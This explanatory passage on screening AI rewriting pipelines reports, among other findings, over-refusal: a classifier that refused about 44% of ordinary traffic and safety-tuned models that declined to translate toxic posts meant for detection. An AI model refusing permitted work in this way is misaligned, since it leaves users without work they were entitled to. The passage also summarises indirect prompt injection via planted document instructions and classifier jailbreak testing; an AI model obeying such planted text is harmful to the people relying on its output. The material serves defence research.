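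Merging creates the same risk even when each input is harmless. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave several agents separate tables, such as customer names, purchases and insurance claims. Together, the tables could reveal that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition had bought equipment to monitor his heart. A questioner tried to collect the pieces from the agents, which had to decide whether to answer.

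With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, two of the models refused only 31–39% of the sensitive requests. When agents also considered what the questioner might already know, they refused 89–97%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 65–76% with lighter defences to 53–62%. Letting the agents pool their histories and vote blocked 86–90% of sensitive requests and kept success on legitimate tasks at 66–70%. The questioner had a correct plan from the start, so leaks should be less frequent in real use.

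Anonymity depends on what a reader can look up as well as on the text. A summary that is anonymous today may identify someone after a new web page appears. An output screen lowers this risk but can't rule it out. It is safer to omit or generalise details that the reader doesn't need, for example by writing "a nurse at a small hospital".

### Instructions planted in documents

Retrieved documents can contain text meant for the model instead of the reader, such as an instruction to recommend a particular job applicant. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. If the rewriter follows the instruction, the summary will be wrong even if the rest of the document is accurate.

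Screening the documents removes some hidden instructions. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes a test with 104 documents, 72 of which contained planted instructions. Without a defence, every planted instruction worked. The detector flagged 94.4% of the 72 documents and none of the 32 clean ones.

| Defence | Planted instructions that worked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Filtering the documents | 16.7% |
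| Marking document text as data, separate from instructions | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

With so few documents, the true success rate could be about 4% despite zero successes in 72 attempts, and the true false alarm rate could be about 9% despite zero false alarms in 32 clean documents.

Separating data from instructions doesn't always work well. In tests for *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time without a defence, and still more than 10% of the time with markers around the retrieved text. *MINE* (2026) points out that filters trained on labelled attacks do worse on unfamiliar ones. It proposes instead keeping only the passages most relevant to the user's question, which requires no examples of attacks. For a summary of a whole document, however, there may be no narrow question to select by.

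Limits on the output add protection. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tests defences against instructions planted in web pages and forum posts. The planted instructions succeeded least often when several defences were combined, including cleaning the documents and telling the model to answer only with quoted, cited passages, and the loss of usefulness was negligible. When testers adapted the instructions to the defences, they succeeded more often against every set-up, but the combination still worked best.

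Code can enforce stricter limits than a prompt can. If the rewriter has no access to email, payments or stored files, a hidden instruction can't make it use them. The instruction can still distort the summary, so the output needs to be checked against the source.

A rewriter can also create an instruction by accident. Suppose a harmless report contains the sentence "The finance office used to ask staff to forward invoices to an outside accountant." A careless rewriter might shorten this to "Forward invoices to the outside accountant," which an agent with access to email could take as a request. The input screen correctly passed the report, which contained no command. A pipeline should therefore also screen the summary before another agent uses it, and a person or a fixed rule should approve any consequential action.

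### Screening the input, the output or both

Anthropic has measured the effect of each arrangement on a chatbot, using attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise restricted content, using written rules about what is and isn't allowed. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier scores the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

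The researchers paid outside testers to look for ways past the classifiers, then compared the defences on a random sample of the testers' prompts.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's own safety training | about 14% |
| With an input classifier | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier blocked most of the attacks, and the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the rest. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a product.

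A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, added far fewer refusals. It reduced the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would still be 3,800 extra refusals a day, presumably most of them of harmless requests.

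Screening the request and the answer separately can miss content that is recognisable only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced separate screens with one classifier that judges the answer in the context of the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier and 13 in 695,000 against separate screens, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as 2.2 times fewer per attempt. With such small counts, a difference at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in four if the two designs were equally good.

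The combined classifier cost about 50% more to run than the separate ones. To reduce this, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passed about 10% of traffic on for a closer look. A flag at this first stage didn't lead to a refusal, so the stage could tolerate many false alarms. With further changes, the final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary conversations and cost less than a fortieth as much as the combined classifier alone. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that reliably got detailed answers to all the test questions.

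These experiments tested answers to questions, so their rates don't apply to summaries or translations. But the design suits a rewriting pipeline, because a screen that has both texts can tell whether an insult was quoted from the source or added by the translator. It can also check that none of the names in the original record appear in the summary.

### Which screens to repeat

Any property in the table needs a fresh screen if a model has written part of the output.

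| Property | What to screen after rewriting |
|---|---|
| No toxic wording | The output in its own language, compared with the source |
| No names or identity numbers | The output, compared with the personal data in the original |
| Anonymity | All the details in the output together, and what readers could find with them |
| No planted instructions | The output, before another agent reads it or acts on it |
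| No dangerous information | The output together with the request |

Code that only copies whole passages from a screened text can't add an insult or a name. If it combines passages from several texts, the output still needs a new anonymity check, because the passages together may identify someone even if none of them does alone.

An input screen is still useful for other reasons. It can refuse a plainly harmful request before the pipeline generates an answer, and a document can be screened once and summarized many times. However, it will also refuse some texts whose rewritten versions would have been harmless or useful. A similar problem arises when the rewriter itself refuses. *Translate, then Detect* reports that safety-tuned models sometimes declined to translate toxic posts, even though the translations were meant to help detect them.

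An input screen also protects the rewriter. If a hidden instruction tells the rewriter to send an email, removing it from the input can prevent that, whereas an output screen might run after the email has gone. Input screening can also keep private data from being disclosed. If a hospital sends patient notes to another company's model, anonymising the summary afterwards is too late, because the company already has the notes.
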